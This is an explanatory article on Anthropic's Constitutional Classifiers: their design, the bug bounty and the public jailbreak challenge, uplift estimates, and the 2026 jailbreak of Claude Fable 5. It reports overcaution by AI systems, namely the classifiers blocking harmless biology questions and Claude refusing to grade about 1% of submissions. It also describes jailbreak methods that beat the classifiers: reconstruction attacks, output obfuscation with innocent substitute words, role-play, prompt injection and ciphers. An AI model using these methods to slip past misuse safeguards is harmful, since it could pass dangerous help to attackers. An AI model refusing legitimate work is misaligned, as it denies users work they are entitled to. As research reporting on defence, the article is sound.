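In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 safeguards, with Constitutional Classifiers as the central defense against misuse. Anthropic had not established that the model had passed the CBRN threshold but could no longer rule it out, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Their constitution added a middle category for uses that might be acceptable but were relevant to the danger.

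These classifiers were smaller than the prototype outsiders had attacked, and Anthropic had aimed for fewer false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that these changes might make them less robust. When tested on successful attacks from the bug bounty, the new version blocked 98.3% and the prototype blocked 93.1%. The test was biased toward the new version because the attackers had designed those prompts to beat the prototype.

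Anthropic planned to use rapid response against jailbreaks that got past the classifiers. It would look for them through a new bug bounty, slower monitoring by more capable classifiers, and contractors who watched public forums and black markets. Staff would then judge how serious each jailbreak was and retrain the classifiers, using jailbreak proliferation among other methods. Anthropic expected these repairs often to take one to ten days, but allowed weeks or months for attacks that required a new kind of defense.

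Anthropic predicted that, with both defenses in place, a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Under that forecast, someone who needed help for 60 days would have a working public jailbreak on up to 12 of them.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the original design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, such as computer code, and asks the model to reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by replacing sensitive terms with innocent ones. An output classifier that checks the answer without the question may then fail to flag it.

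These disguises also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the question as the model writes it. It was more robust but used 50% more compute, because a larger model now checked the output.

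To reduce the computation required, Anthropic added a smaller classifier that checks all traffic first and passes about 10% of it to the larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Computation fell by a factor of 5.4. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier accounts for a factor of three, and the other changes account for less than a factor of two.

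The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which uses numbers that the guarded model has already computed while processing and generating text. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, which takes almost no extra computation. During training, the researchers average this score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger the probe.

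They also changed the loss. The original method gives every token the label of the whole answer. Because a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same words, this pushes the score for the shared opening toward 0.5. The new loss gives more weight to tokens with high scores, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score with little penalty.

When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines the probe's score, weighted at 55%, with a larger classifier's score, weighted at 45%. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

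The table compares the four systems. In it, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
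| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe with larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to compute and that its refusal rate is 87% lower than that of the original classifiers. That percentage compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Compared with the older design in the table, the refusal rate is only about a third lower, and two of the intermediate systems refused even less than the final one.

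The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the table suggests. At the older design's rate, red teamers would have found three or four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries on average, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and payments also changed between some of the tests. Red teamers found no universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,700 hours. Bug bounty participants found none for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

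### Late 2026

Classifiers still protect Anthropic's most capable public models, but they now cover far more. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones, covering cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. A less capable Claude model answers the requests they flag, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A false alarm therefore usually means the user gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none.

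Rapid response was soon tested in public. Amazon researchers found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded on 12 June with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked that specific technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

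The constitution also helped reduce over-refusal. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that this had cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted.

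Fable 5.1 followed in September with additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model, which Anthropic released with a different level of safeguards.

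## February 2025: what human attackers achieved and how the results were received

Outsiders attacked Constitutional Classifiers in two organized tests. Before the paper appeared, invited participants in a paid bug bounty spent two months trying to jailbreak the prototype. In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version designed to block chemical weapons content.

### The bug bounty

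Anthropic ran the bug bounty with HackerOne, a company that organizes such programs, and invited 405 of the 800 applicants based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three. Anthropic explained the design of the defense to participants and gave them ten questions about CBRN weapons. A jailbreak report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

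Press accounts usually mention 3,000 hours of attacks, which is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into blocks of time and assumed a participant was working throughout any block that contained a query. They chose the block length that produced the closest match to the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. Their estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The true figure may be lower, because participants may have overstated their hours.

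To grade the answers, Sharma and colleagues first asked helpful-only models the same questions. A language model then compiled a rubric for each question, listing the information these replies usually contained. A language model also checked how much of that information a participant's answer covered. An answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only average. On one rubric of twelve topics, the helpful-only average was 9.2, so an answer had to cover five topics to pass.

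Participants submitted 113 reports. No report passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report passed on more than five. The most successful participant passed on six with all of their reports combined. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest.

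One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced its success to a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count the report against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a test of them, but a real attacker would still have received the leaked text.

Some answers that were not very dangerous also scored high on the rubrics. In many of the best-scoring reports, the participant had reworded a question to sound innocent or had drawn out an answer so long that it touched on many rubric topics. One submission never mentioned the substance and still covered eight of the twelve topics. Sharma and colleagues examined such answers by hand and found that many lacked the context someone would need to act on them. The half-detail results therefore probably overstate how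 much dangerous help participants obtained.

The strict results may instead understate what attackers could achieve, because an answer with half the detail earned the payment and participants had little reason to improve it. However, for most of the program they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed, feedback that a real attacker would not get.

### From answers to uplift

Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to illustrate what these results might mean for someone attempting a long scientific process. The attacker has to complete every step. The chance of completing a step is 95% with an answer as detailed as a helpful-only model's, 50% with half the detail, and 5% with less. Going by the best participant's six out of ten, the attacker gets a fully detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. The average chance of completing a step is then:

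$$0.6\times 0.95+0.4\times 0.50=0.77$$

Without classifiers it is 0.95. The difference is modest for one step but compounds over many. For a process of 50 steps, the average chance of finishing falls by a factor of:

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.77}\right)^{50}\approx 36{,}000$$

Sharma and colleagues report a larger reduction, about 100,000-fold, because they give the median instead of the average. In the median run, the attacker gets half-detailed answers at 20 of the 50 steps. Each half-detailed answer cuts the chance of success by a factor of 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, so 20 of them cut it by a factor of $1.9^{20}$, or about 376,000. They report only the order of magnitude. The average reduction is smaller because a few lucky runs, with far fewer half-detailed answers, raise the average chance of success.

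The inputs favor the attacker because they come from the best of more than a hundred participants, with every answer assumed to have at least half the detail. But the size of the reduction also depends heavily on assuming that the attacker gets only one try at each step and that success at each step is independent of the others. The table shows how changing these two assumptions affects a 50-step process.

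| Assumption | Chance of finishing without classifiers | Chance with classifiers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try, independent steps | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |
| One retry per step | 88% | 6.6% | 13-fold |
| Two retries per step | 99% | 54% | 1.8-fold |
| Same level of detail at every step | 7.7% | 4.6% | 1.7-fold |
| Universal jailbreak | 7.7% | 7.7% | None |

In the rows with retries, the attacker notices every failure and can retry the step, with or without classifiers. This overestimates beginners, who may not discover a mistake until much later. Still, Sharma and colleagues accept that non-experts could probably recover from some errors by asking further questions, and a single retry per step removes nearly all of the 36,000-fold benefit.

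In the fourth row, the attacker has a 60% chance of a jailbreak that produces full detail at every step and a 40% chance of one that produces half the detail at every step. Real jailbreaks probably fall between this case and full independence, since one that works on a question is likely to work on similar questions. A universal jailbreak produces full detail at every step, so the classifiers no longer help.

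The model could also understate the protection because it treats all steps as equally difficult. If an essential step resembled the question answered in only four reports, the classifiers might stop an attacker whose jailbreak worked on every other step. The model is more useful for explaining why Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks than for estimating the risk.

### The public challenge

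On 3 February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online with eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels. That day VentureBeat reported that a bug in the interface let people advance without jailbreaking the model. One of them was Pliny, who had jailbroken GPT-4o within hours of its launch. On 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

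Someone first passed all eight levels on the sixth day of the challenge. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, announced the pass on 9 February. He added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, The Decoder (2025) reported. Someone found one by the time the challenge closed on 10 February.

Four individuals or teams cleared all eight levels. Valen Tagliabue was the first. He and Andres Aldana used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova found the universal jailbreak. Anthropic's announcement describes Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak as borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and, for the last one, worked only when the prompt already contained parts of the answer. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, including $25,000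 for the two entrants who had not won either of the advertised prizes.

The most successful methods were role-play, prompt injection, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and encodings, such as ciphers, that hid the answer from the output classifier.

Anthropic reports that 13,960 people tried the demo, having more than 800,000 chats with the system and spending more than 10,000 hours on it. Of these, 339 passed at least one question, and they accounted for more than 300,000 of the chats and about 3,700 of the hours. About one in 85 of this smaller group cleared every level, compared with one in 3,500 of everyone who tried. Anthropic used the smaller group to see how the system held up against people with jailbreaking experience. But this group excludes any experienced attacker who failed every question, so one in 85 may overstate how often skilled people succeeded.

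The bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours, which is only weak evidence that the prototype was harder to break than the challenge's system. At the challenge's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers working as long as those in the bug bounty would find none about 28% of the time by chance. The two tests also used different questions and covered different weapons.

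Claude graded the submissions by comparing them with an unguarded model's answers, but it refused to grade about 1% of them, including 10% of those for question 4. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. Most of the people affected had asked for another grading. Anthropic also regraded the submissions of two people who had passed question 7 but not question 8, and the number of full passes remained at four.

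Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the model's instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and patch the weaknesses they found. The challenge therefore tested the classifiers without rapid response as a second layer. Both points are fair, but a real attacker could work for longer than a week and keep a successful jailbreak secret.

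### Reactions

Alex Robey, who studies jailbreaks at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that the system was "at the frontier of blocking harmful queries" and that tests on this scale were rare. Robey had taken part in the bug bounty and complained that the system often refused basic, harmless questions about biology and chemistry. That fits the 44% refusal rate of the prototype, which Anthropic had since improved. The same article, written by Will Douglas Heaven and also published by SecurityInfoWatch as *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), reported that nobody had got Claude to answer more than five of the ten questions. This is true of individual reports under the strict standard, but not under the half-detail standard.

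Yuekang Li of the University of New South Wales raised a more technical objection in the same article, arguing that a user could "easily bypass" such a filter by communicating with a capable model in a cipher. The challenge partly supported Li, since ciphers were among the methods that worked best even though the input classifier had been trained against them. But no one fully passed the challenge for five days, which suggests that bypassing the filter was not easy.

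The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the bug bounty had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic did pay for partial success, and the paper reports how many questions each jailbreak answered. But the headline result leaves out partial success, so it reveals little about the risk from an expert who needs only one answer. Willison also put the challenge's first question, about safety precautions, to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which answered it, so passing the first level was not evidence of much uplift.

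Some people objected that the public challenge offered no money at first. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a Twitter user who accused Anthropic of "having the community do your work for you with no reward". Anthropic had paid participants in the bug bounty, and it added prizes to the public challenge on the third day. It did not give a reason in its change log.

After someone first got through all eight questions, The Decoder wrote that the person had bypassed all the model's security mechanisms. That was accurate for the eight questions, but the person had not found one method that worked on all of them. Leike's distinction between these two kinds of success mattered less after 13 February, when Anthropic confirmed the universal jailbreak.

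Mrinank Sharma, who led the research, had already told MIT Technology Review that the system was not bulletproof. He said the important question was how much effort a jailbreak would take, because enough effort would deter many people. As a rough answer, the challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of work by people who could pass at least one question. But only the discoverer has to put in that effort, because once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it until the developer patches it. Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at Cisco, expected attackers and defenders to keep overtaking each other. In Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, he said the biggest risk was that organizations would assume their defenses worked every time.

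### The dispute of June 2026

The export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 reopened the debate about how much a narrow jailbreak matters, this time over cybersecurity rather than CBRN weapons. The US Commerce Department's order also covered Claude Mythos 5 and required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. The news site AInauten reported that Anthropic called the jailbreak's effects minimal, while the National Security Agency concluded that users could disable Fable 5's safeguards and reach restricted abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The security specialist Katie Moussouris told The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison (2026),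 that Fable had refused to review insecure code but had agreed to fix it, which was "the model working as intended" for defenders. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, with Mythos 5 still limited to selected US organizations. Anthropic then published a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0, however many tasks it works on. Anthropic can raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if a single answer is dangerous enough.
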